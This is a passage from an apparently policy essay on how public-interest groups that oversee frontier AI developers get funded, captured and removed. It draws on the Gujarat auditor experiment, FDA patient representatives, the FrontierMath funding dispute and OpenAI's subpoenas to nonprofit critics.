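In Rose's survey, 22 leaders, or 8 percent, said they felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests. Even if all 22 led groups with industry money, they would be only about 13 percent of the leaders of such groups. This is some evidence against the most cynical view of corporate grants, but a leader may not want to admit to pressure, and one who already shares the donor's opinions won't feel any.

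The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invites patient and consumer representatives to the committees that advise it on new drugs, which gives them something like the seat a public-interest group would have in tripartite regulation. In the newest study, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) checked 234 committee meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of the meetings, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy organisation that drug companies funded that year. At 11 percent of the meetings, the funders included the company whose drug the committee was reviewing.

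These figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted a group as having no drug-company donors when they couldn't identify any. The public often had no way to know about these ties. Representatives frequently didn't disclose them at the meeting, and the FDA's disclosure form is designed mainly for scientists. The section on such ties, titled "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 percent of the form.

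None of these three studies tested whether the money changed what the representatives or groups did. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*, a systematic review, concludes that the effect of funding on patient organisations' views "remains unclear". It did find some evidence that people who spoke at public hearings were more likely to favour approving a drug if they had financial ties to industry. The money may have persuaded them, or they may have been patients who already wanted the drug and attended with companies' help.

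Patients and drug companies may also have more in common than the public and a frontier developer do. Both usually want new drugs to reach the market, but they disagree about the price. A patient group could therefore campaign sincerely and effectively for faster approval while keeping quiet about what the drug costs. An AI group might similarly press a developer hard on child safety, which the developer was already working on, while avoiding the question of whether the developer should delay a model.

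### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that payment arrangements cause dishonesty comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, picking them by lottery.

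Under the old system, factories chose and paid their auditors. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could withdraw a firm's licence for filing inaccurate reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. In 29 percent of cases, auditors reported pollution as within the legal limit when it wasn't.

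The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the pool paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

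Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Those factories had good reason to clean up, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Because a lottery decided which factories were in each half, the new arrangement almost certainly caused the difference. But the researchers introduced it as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and a higher fee does little good if nobody checks the results. Accuracy seems to have improved further when the bonuses began, but that comparison wasn't randomized.

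Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the pool paid them. This should worry a selector who relies on finding a group of unusually good character, because an honest group may become less honest if a developer pays it. An ordinary group may also do well under a better arrangement.

The Illinois audits will share the old Gujarat system's main weakness, since the developer will choose and pay its auditor. They may still be better, because an auditor of a famous AI company has more reputation to lose than an auditor of a small textile plant.

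The experiment is less directly relevant to a public-interest group, whose main job is to argue rather than measure. Engineers can check a pollution reading by repeating it, but nobody can check in that way whether a group should have sued. A selector could still check the factual part of the group's work, for example by having an outside expert re-examine one in five of the safety reports the group accepted, without telling the group which ones.

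### Developers' money in AI

The best-known dispute over developer funding in AI concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, introduced it in November 2024 but didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded it until late December, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems for it hadn't known about the funding.

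Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in January 2025. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time of the announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was withholding some material so it could check the results independently.

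None of this shows that OpenAI's money made the problems easier or its score higher. But the secrecy itself did harm, because mathematicians who might have objected to working for OpenAI didn't get to decide whether to do so. A group that holds the seat should therefore never sign a contract that hides who funds it, even for a few weeks.

METR doesn't charge developers for its investigations, but free computing credits like those it used in the Hugging Face case can still make a group dependent on the developer that provides them. A group that can't afford to replace the credits may hesitate to publish something that would make the developer withdraw them.

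Developers also give money to groups that don't evaluate models. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. The recipients could decide how to spend the money. That is better than paying only for projects that OpenAI likes, but recipients can still hope for another grant. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million gift, also unrestricted, from Coca-Cola's foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as unclear.

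Most nonprofits that accept a developer's grant will never want to enforce AI law, and a food bank, for example, has little reason to refuse the money. But these grants would become a problem if the selector used a council of groups, because members might favor a developer without being asked if it had funded a third of them.

### Comparing ways to pay

There are several ways to keep the developer from deciding who gets paid, but each gives somebody else influence over the group.

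| Method | What it prevents | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers, paid into a common pool | A developer can't choose whom to fund or cut off a critic | Whoever runs the pool can favor its friends |
| Public grant for a fixed term | The group needs no developer money and can't lose its grant halfway through | Officials can refuse to renew the grant of a group that embarrasses them |
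| Intervenor compensation, which repays a group after a case | Nobody can buy the group's goodwill in advance | The group has to please the body that decides whether to repay it |
| Philanthropy | Neither the developer nor the regulator controls the budget | A few donors can end the group's work, or steer it towards their own aims |
| Members' dues | No single payer can threaten the group | Leaders may pick dramatic fights to attract members |

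Vouchers would let citizens direct the money, but advertising could then decide who got it.

#### A levy

A levy has the great advantage that a developer that dislikes the group can't stop paying. It also wouldn't cost much. A levy of 0.05 percent of revenue would take $250,000 a year from the smallest company that the Illinois law covers, and $10 million from a company with revenue of $20 billion.

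But if a group's budget rises with the industry's revenue, the group benefits when the industry grows. If it persuaded a developer to delay a model and the developer's revenue fell, the group's income would fall too. The legislature can avoid this by fixing the group's budget first and then dividing the cost among developers. If one developer earns less, the others pay slightly more and the group receives the same amount.

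#### A fixed-term grant

A long grant postpones the pressure to please the funder but doesn't remove it. Suppose the funder of the group that receives $300,000 a year now commits the money for five years at a time. In the first year, the renewals the group could lose by annoying the funder are worth about $490,000 to it, compared with $1.2 million under annual grants. By the fifth year they are worth $1.2 million again, so the group may then be as timid as one that has to reapply annually.

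A grant that can't be renewed solves this problem, but the group then has to leave just as it becomes experienced. A better solution is for someone other than the regulator to decide on renewal, a year or two before the money runs out. A group that loses its grant would then have time to finish its lawsuits.

#### Intervenor compensation

California already has a system for paying outside groups to argue with electricity and telephone companies. Under the state's Public Utilities Code, a group that represents customers can ask the Public Utilities Commission to have its costs repaid after a case. The group must show that taking part would otherwise cause it financial hardship and that it contributed substantially to the decision. The utility pays, then recovers the money through customers' bills. The commission can have the group repaid in full even if it adopts only part of the group's argument.

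This rewards useful work and lets several groups compete. But the regulator decides what was useful, so a group that told a captured regulator it was wrong might make the best argument in the case and receive nothing. In AI cases, a court or an independent panel could decide what was useful instead.

The group also has to pay its staff while it waits to be repaid, and it bears the risk that it won't be. If a case costs $500,000 and the group has a 60 percent chance of getting exactly that back, it loses $200,000 on average each time. Small groups can't survive that for long. Groups are also repaid only for formal cases, so one that quietly persuaded a developer to run another test might receive less than one that started a formal dispute.

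#### Philanthropy and dues

Donations give a group the most freedom from government, which is valuable if the regulator is captured. But they are unreliable, because a foundation can lose interest in AI or develop its own view of what the group should demand.

Dues fit best with Ayres and Braithwaite's requirement that the group be democratic, since the people who pay can also vote. But raising $5 million a year would take 250,000 members paying $20 each, and few groups could persuade that many people to pay for someone to read safety reports on their behalf. Dues are more realistic for an existing membership organisation, such as a union, that needs money only for its AI work.

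### When the Federal Trade Commission paid participants

An American programme from the 1970s shows what can happen when a regulator chooses which groups to fund. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 let the Federal Trade Commission spend up to $1 million a year on applicants' lawyers and expert witnesses when it wrote rules against unfair business practices. Applicants qualified only if they could not afford to take part otherwise, and if they represented an interest that the commission needed to hear and nobody else would represent adequately.

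The commission decided who met this test. Businesses and their allies in Congress complained that most of the money went to groups that supported the rules the commission's staff had proposed. Congress tightened the limits on the programme in 1980 and later abolished it.

The complaint doesn't prove the commission was biased, because companies that opposed a rule could usually pay their own lawyers, so most applicants who qualified would have supported it anyway. But a group that hoped for money in the next proceeding had a reason to agree with the staff in this one, and officials are more likely to judge an argument necessary when they already believe it.

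At the time, the commission was trying to be tougher on business, so the groups allied with it were tough too. A captured AI regulator could use the same discretion to fund lenient groups. It could avoid openly rejecting its critics by concluding that another group already represented their interest.

The programme was also easy to abolish, because the companies that disliked it had influence in Congress and few groups benefited from it. An AI levy would face the same danger. A multi-year budget would at least prevent the legislature from cutting off a group's funding in the middle of a dispute with a large developer.

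### A budget for the frontier AI seat

For frontier AI, a levy on developers is probably the best main source of money, as long as the regulator doesn't control it. The legislature could set a budget of, say, $5 million a year for the group in the seat and the standby group, and divide the cost among developers by revenue. The council that selects the groups would decide on renewals, and an office with no say in the choice would send the payments. The group could raise dues and donations for its other work, with a cap on how much any one donor could give.

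The group's budget has to be large enough for its work. Gujarat's auditors couldn't have measured pollution properly for the fee that factories paid, and a group that can't afford to test a model has to take the developer's word. The pool should also pay for computing, at the prices the developer charges other customers, so that the group never has to ask for free credits.

The group should accept nothing from a developer outside the levy while it holds the seat. Enforcing that rule requires better records than patient groups keep. Canada has three sources of information about drug companies' payments to patient groups: the groups' declarations to the national drug-review agency, their websites, and the companies' voluntary disclosures. *Information About Canadian Patient Groups’ Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (Lexchin, 2025) compared the three and found them incomplete and inconsistent.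 *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* reports that 48 percent of the groups in an Australian sample funded by drug companies didn't disclose the money.

Developers and groups should therefore each have to report every payment, so that anyone can compare the two lists. The reports should give exact amounts, dates and purposes, and should cover credits, gifts from executives and money that passes through another nonprofit. The same duty should apply to every group on the selecting council, since a developer that can't fund the group in the seat may try to fund the people who choose it.

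## Capture through access, careers and rival interests, and how to remove a captured group

A levy can stop a developer from buying a group's goodwill, but the developer still controls other things the group wants, such as information, good jobs and friendly meetings. A group may also become lenient because it shares the developer's worldview, or it may come under someone else's influence. Payment records reveal few of these problems.

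### Dependence on access

METR admitted that its wish to keep good relations with AI companies affected some of its drafting in the Hugging Face investigation. A legal right to information reduces this pressure, but a developer can still reward a friendly group in small ways. If the law entitles groups to a model's test results, the developer can comply by sending a critical group 3,000 unlabelled files, while giving a friendly group the results and an afternoon with the engineer who designed the test.

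The legislature should therefore define the group's access. It could list the documents the developer must share, set a deadline of ten working days for answering requests, and let the group interview anyone who worked on a test. An independent office could publish a log of response times. If the developer answered in five days before the group threatened to sue and in thirty days afterwards, the group's members would see the change.

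Regulators can also make a group dependent on them. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that regulators who want to get tough with a firm while staying friendly with it often leak information to groups that will pressure the agency. A group that gets its best material from leaks may hesitate to criticize the official who supplies it. Giving the group a right to see the regulator's files makes the leaks unnecessary.

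### Confidentiality agreements

A group that sees a developer's confidential information has to promise to protect it, but the developer shouldn't write the terms. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the outcry. An outside group has no equity to lose, but a developer could sue it for damages or threaten to cut off its access.

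The size of the penalty matters as much as the wording. If a group with a budget of $5 million could owe $20 million for revealing too much, its lawyers would tell it to reveal almost nothing.

The legislature could write one standard agreement and cap the damages for honest mistakes. The group should always be free to announce that it objected to a release, that the developer refused to give it information, or that it asked the regulator to act. If the group and the developer disagree about whether a passage is secret, a judge should decide within days, because a warning about a model is much less useful after its release.

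### Hopes of a job

Developers want to hire the same people the group needs. Suppose an analyst earns $150,000 at the group and could earn $500,000 at a developer. If going easy on that developer in one report raises her chance of a job offer by ten percentage points, it raises her expected pay by $35,000 in the first year alone. She has this incentive even if the developer has never discussed a job with her.

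Making a member of the public-interest group's staff wait a year before joining the developer helps less than it seems to. If she values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, the wait lowers the job's value to her by only a fifth. California's legislators dropped even this rule from their law on AI auditors.

A longer ban would discourage good applicants. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a revolving door between industry and regulator makes both useful cooperation and harmful capture more likely, so a complete ban on such moves would lose some of that cooperation. A milder rule would require staff to report job talks with a developer as soon as they began and to stop working on that developer's cases. The group could also require someone with no wish to work in the industry to co-sign any decision to drop an objection.

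Even people who already work at an AI company can worry that criticizing it will hurt their careers. In 2025 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly questioned how the company had treated some of its critics. He began, "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. An analyst at a public-interest group who hoped to work at OpenAI might decide not to criticize it.

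### Dislike of conflict

Braithwaite's research on nursing homes suggested that some inspectors left the industry for government partly because they wanted a job with fewer worries. Such people won't seek conflict with the managers they inspect.

Officials find it harder to refuse people they meet in person. Robert Kagan studied the agency that ran the American wage and price freeze of 1971 and found that applicants were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer if they made their case in person instead of in writing. This was true of small businesses, giant corporations and unions. Some of those answers were probably better decisions, because the officials had learned more about the applicant's problem, but officials who wanted to be liked would also have been more accommodating in person.

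Ayres and Braithwaite think tripartism largely removes this motive for the regulator, because going easy on the firm now brings it into conflict with the group. The group has no such reason to be firm unless going easy would anger its members or a rival.

The group can reduce the pressure by separating its negotiator from the person who decides whether to sue. Before each meeting, the negotiator would write down what she wanted, and after it, what she had accepted. A colleague who had never met the developer's managers would then decide whether to sue based on that record.

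### Shared beliefs

A firm can sometimes win a guardian over without doing anything. Ayres and Braithwaite mention people who believe that what is good for General Motors is good for America, perhaps partly because people who believe this tend to succeed.

A group might believe that one AI developer is more careful than its rivals, and that the world is therefore safer if that developer stays ahead. It might then overlook a test the developer skipped, because a delay would help a more reckless company. Even if the belief were true, the group would be enforcing the law against every developer except the one it favored, and that developer would have less reason to remain careful.

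Rules about money and jobs can't prevent this, since the group is sincere. Hiring people from outside the developers' social circle would help. Before opening a developer's file, the group could also decide which failures would make it object, and have someone remove the developer's name from it where possible, though experienced analysts would sometimes recognise the developer anyway.

### Fourth interests

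A group can also serve a fourth interest, meaning a party other than the regulator, the regulated firm or the group itself, such as a donor, a political party or a rival firm. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a trade unionist who puts a left-wing party first and leads workers into struggles that leave them worse off than negotiation would have.

In the capture model, a fair-minded group with a capture weight of 0.4 gets 6 for leaving an honest developer alone and 4.8 for attacking it, so a rival can make the group hostile by adding more than 1.2 to the value of attacking. The same group gets 5 for punishing a developer that cheats and 3.2 for sparing it, so the developer would have to add more than 1.8 to the value of sparing it. These payoffs are invented, but they show that a group can be good at resisting the developer and still be easy for a rival to use.

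A rival may be able to influence the group without paying it, by sending it true evidence that a competitor broke the law. The group should use such evidence, but also tell the regulator where it came from and check whether the rival has done the same thing. If the group has sued one developer four times and never investigated another with similar conduct, its members should ask why.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

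OpenAI suspected that several of its critics might be helping a rival. In 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competing developer, was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

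OpenAI sent nine requests for documents to Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had campaigned for SB 53, a California law on transparency at large AI companies. The blogger thezvi reprinted the requests in *OpenAI #15*, a post hostile to OpenAI. Most mentioned Musk, and some also mentioned Meta. But OpenAI also asked for a list of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates, and all its documents about OpenAI's governance or SB 53.

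The table compares the public statements of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, with those of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project. OpenAI subpoenaed both groups.

| Question | The nonprofits' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI send the subpoenas? | Calvin believes it used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics | Kwon called them a routine way to find out who funded groups that had sided with Musk |
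| Did Musk fund the groups? | Both men said he didn't, and that they had never spoken to him | Kwon said Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding and most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered |
| Why were the requests so broad? | Both men said OpenAI could have asked only about Musk | Kwon said broad wording is standard and lawyers then negotiate it down |
| Was SB 53 the real target? | Calvin said the subpoena arrived while legislators were still debating the bill | Kwon said OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill and had only suggested aligning it with other standards |

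OpenAI had a legitimate question about who funded the groups, because a competitor could gain from blocking its restructuring and Encode had supported that competitor's owner in court. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". But her accusation isn't evidence that a competitor paid them, and Kwon presented this as a question OpenAI wanted answered.

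The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI wanted to know how much each of The Midas Project's donors had given, and when. The requests also went well beyond funding. Johnston said complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Kwon may be right that lawyers usually ask for too much and then bargain, but bargaining is expensive for a group with three employees. The breadth of the requests makes the complaint of intimidation plausible, but it doesn't prove what OpenAI intended.

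The courts haven't settled whether OpenAI treated the nonprofits fairly. In August 2025 a magistrate judge stopped OpenAI for the time being from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer to buy the company and any role Meta had played (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 2025). OpenAI later won at trial against Musk (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026).

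A subpoena can hurt a group even if the group hands over very little. In Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover his group after the news coverage. Other nonprofits may also become more careful. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that the OpenAI Foundation, which makes grants to nonprofits, has also subpoenaed nonprofit critics.

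A law creating the seat could address a developer's reasonable questions about rival funding without exposing the group to such broad demands. The office that holds the group's funding records could certify whether any rival developer, or anyone who owns a large share of one, had given the group money. A developer with specific grounds for doubt could ask a judge to check the records, but shouldn't be able to demand the group's messages to legislators, journalists or whistleblowers. The group's budget should also cover legal defence and insurance.

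### The safeguards Ayres and Braithwaite propose

Ayres and Braithwaite rely mainly on contestable guardianship to prevent capture, with the group's members and rivals able to see the deals it makes. This also helps against fourth interests, because members who can see what they have gained from cooperation are less likely to follow a leader who prefers conflict because it benefits her party.

Their proposal to shift power away from groups that are losing popular support would be harder to apply, because popularity is a poor guide to capture. A group might lose supporters because it delayed a chatbot that millions of people wanted, or gain them by suing a developer that had done nothing wrong. The selector should treat falling support as a reason to examine a group's work, but not as enough reason to remove the group.

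Social disapproval takes less effort than removal and can start much earlier. Axelrod called a norm of punishing people who fail to punish wrongdoing a "metanorm". In his computer simulations, adding one could greatly improve the chances of stable compliance. Under a metanorm, colleagues and allied organisations would criticise a representative of the group who let a developer get away with cheating.

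Braithwaite thinks such criticism works best when it condemns the act but still treats the person with respect, an approach he calls reintegrative shaming. A representative who hears "you should have demanded the second test" may explain herself or change her mind, but is more likely to get angry and stop listening if critics call her a sellout.

People also care most about the opinions of those they respect. If a representative's closest friends work for AI developers, she may face more disapproval for suing than for staying quiet. The group would need to build its own professional circle, perhaps with enforcement lawyers and safety inspectors from other industries.

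Besides dismissing baseless cases, judges can limit what a group demands. Many safety laws require compliance only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Ayres and Braithwaite think this wording could help judges stop a group from imposing costs out of proportion to the benefit. Courts do much less about a captured group's leniency, because judges never see the cases it decides not to bring.

### When rivals can't see the evidence

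Nearly all of these safeguards require people outside the group to know what it did. In frontier AI, publishing everything could help someone steal a model or use it to build a weapon. But if only the group can read the file, no rival can show that it ignored a violation. The table compares three ways to give outsiders some ability to check the group's work.

| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
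|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Most of the file, once the danger has passed | The check comes late, and some secrets never become safe to publish |
| A second cleared group | Everything at once, but only its approved staff see it | Ordinary members still can't check, and the two groups may come to think alike |
| Published dissents | That someone who saw the evidence disagreed, and roughly why | Nobody dissents if everyone involved shares the same beliefs |

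Delayed publication deters bad decisions better than it corrects them. If the group's files were published after 18 months, a developer that released a model every six months would have released three more by then. But if a representative cares 80 percent as much about her reputation a year from now as about her reputation today, disgrace in 18 months would still matter to her about 72 percent as much as immediate disgrace.

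A second cleared group can act in time, and the standby group could fill this role because it would already be reading the files. But it would depend on the same developer for information and perhaps for future jobs, so the developer might capture both groups.

Published dissents inform the public without revealing how a model works. For example, the standby group could write, "We would have made the developer repeat its biological weapons test. The group accepted the first result." Members could then question their representative. The representative's staff should have the same right to publish a dissent, and the developer should not be able to edit the conclusion.

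For frontier AI, using all three is probably best. The standby group would read the files and publish any dissent within days. It would expect most of the evidence to come out after 18 months, which would discourage it from inventing disagreements to win the seat. A judge could keep dangerous passages secret for longer.

### Detecting capture

#### Comparing objections

A group may raise few objections because the developer is behaving well, so other reviewers have to read the same files to check for capture. Suppose the group, the standby group and an independent expert each review the same twenty files. The group objects to three, the standby group to ten and the expert to nine. The standby group may object too often because it wants the seat, so the fairest comparison is with problems that both it and the expert found independently. If they agreed on eight problems and the group raised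 only two of them, the group should explain why it didn't raise the other six.

#### Changes of position

Suppose a group wrote in March that an AI model needed ten weeks of testing, then accepted six in May. It may have had a good reason. In Tai's model, the best official is often one who starts out sceptical but responds to good information. The selector should therefore check the group's file for the evidence that changed its mind. The change is probably innocent if the file contains a new test result, but someone should investigate if it records only a social meeting with the developer.

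#### Planted violations

An independent office could also test the group by slipping in safety reports altered to contain violations and checking whether the group noticed them. The group would send its draft objections to that office, which would remove any about planted cases before the developer saw them. The developer shouldn't know which cases were fake, or it could warn a friendly group.

Suppose the group normally spots 80 percent of such violations, and the office plants ten. If the group is still working at its usual standard and each case is independent, the chance that it spots exactly *k* of them is

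C(10, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from ten. Adding the results for 0 to 4 gives 0.0064, or about 0.6 percent. A score of four or lower would therefore be strong evidence that something had changed. A score of six or lower would happen about 12 percent of the time, so it would prove little.

The test misses many groups that have become worse. A group that now spots only half the violations would still pass, with a score of five or more, about 62 percent of the time. If the test used twenty planted cases and failed any group that spotted eleven or fewer, that group would pass only about 25 percent of the time, while a group that still spots 80 percent of violations would fail about 1 percent of the time.

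Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If the office ran the test with ten cases every year for ten years, a group that never got worse would have about a 6 percent chance of failing at least once. And if all ten planted cases required the same skill, one gap in the group's knowledge could make it miss all of them.

The test can't distinguish capture from incompetence. An incompetent group might spot 40 percent of violations and report them all, while a captured group might spot 80 percent and report only half of those. Both report 40 percent on average, and if the captured group chooses which to report at random, the two have the same chance of every possible score. Planting more cases would measure the 40 percent more accurately but wouldn't show whether capture or incompetence caused it.

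Other evidence can help distinguish capture from lack of skill. If the analysts' notes mention violations that their leaders left out of the final report, the group had the skill to find them. If the group does badly on one developer's reports but well on others', it may be favoring that developer, or it may find that developer's methods harder to understand. Shared beliefs could also make the group lenient with every developer.

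The office should include some reports with no violations too. Otherwise a zealous group could score ten out of ten by objecting to everything.

### Removing a captured group

The removal procedure should begin with mild steps. Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to try persuasion first, then escalate through penalties, and revoke a licence only as a last resort. A selector could similarly warn the group first, then require a new representative, and take away the seat only if that failed or the group's leaders were involved.

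#### What should start a review

| Trigger | First step |
|---|---|
| A hidden payment or job negotiation with a developer or its rival | Suspend the person and find out whether the leaders knew |
| A failed test with planted violations | Run a larger test and read the analysts' notes |
| A change of position with no recorded reason | Demand a written explanation within 14 days |
| Repeated failure to raise problems that other reviewers found | Have an outside expert re-examine the files |
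| Several lawsuits that judges dismiss as baseless | Check for zeal and for the influence of a fourth interest |

A bribe should count against a representative even if the decision it bought was right. A representative who takes money to leave an honest developer alone does what a fair guardian would have done anyway, and the result counts as an improvement in the capture model. Ayres and Braithwaite still condemn the bribe, because they care about means as well as ends.

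#### Who decides

The decision to remove a public-interest group could rest with a panel of three: a retired judge named by a court, a technical expert with no financial ties to any developer, and a delegate chosen by lot from council groups that had agreed not to seek the seat for five years. Neither the regulator nor the developer should make this decision, since either might want to get rid of a good group. The council that selects the group also has a conflict of interest, because some of its members may want the seat. If the panel removed the group, the council would choose the next one.

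#### The hearing

The panel should give the group the accusations and evidence in writing, and 30 days to answer. It could hear secret evidence in private, with a cleared lawyer for the group present. The developer and the regulator could testify but not vote. The panel would publish its decision within 60 days of the answer, with reasons and any dissent.

The panel should be able to remove a group for poor work without proving capture, because the people the law protects need a competent guardian whether the group was captured or just incompetent. But the panel should find capture only if it has evidence of a motive or of deliberate silence. A group removed for incompetence could hire better staff and apply again, while a captured one would have to wait several years and replace its leaders.

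One appeal to a court against removal, with a short deadline, would be enough. Fear of capture once led American groups and judges to challenge agencies' discretion in court so often that power inside the agencies shifted towards the people who defended policies there. Unlimited appeals against removal could similarly shift power inside the public-interest group towards the people who defend it in court.

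#### Who watches the developer in the meantime

The process could take three months, and a fast developer might release a model or two in that time. During the hearing, the standby group should receive full powers alongside the accused group, and each could sue separately. This would prevent anyone from using an accusation to create a gap in oversight. The panel should suspend the accused group completely only if it had strong evidence of bribery or leaked secrets. If the panel removed the group, the standby group would take over its lawsuits until the council chose a replacement.

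#### Protecting an inconvenient group

The statute should list the only grounds for removal and rule out removing a group for criticising the regulator, campaigning for a stricter law, or losing a lawsuit that had a reasonable basis. No official should be able to dismiss the group by order, as Mulvaney dismissed the Consumer Advisory Board. The group's pay and access should continue until the panel decides.

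A developer should be able to report a leak or a conflict of interest, but the panel should first check whether the report includes evidence. The panel could make a developer that repeatedly files baseless complaints pay the group's costs.

Governments can also harass a group without removing it. Courts sometimes stop them. One blocked a subpoena from West Virginia's attorney general to environmental nonprofits, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). The group should be able to ask a judge for the same protection before it hands over any documents. A legislature could still abolish the seat, but only by a public vote.
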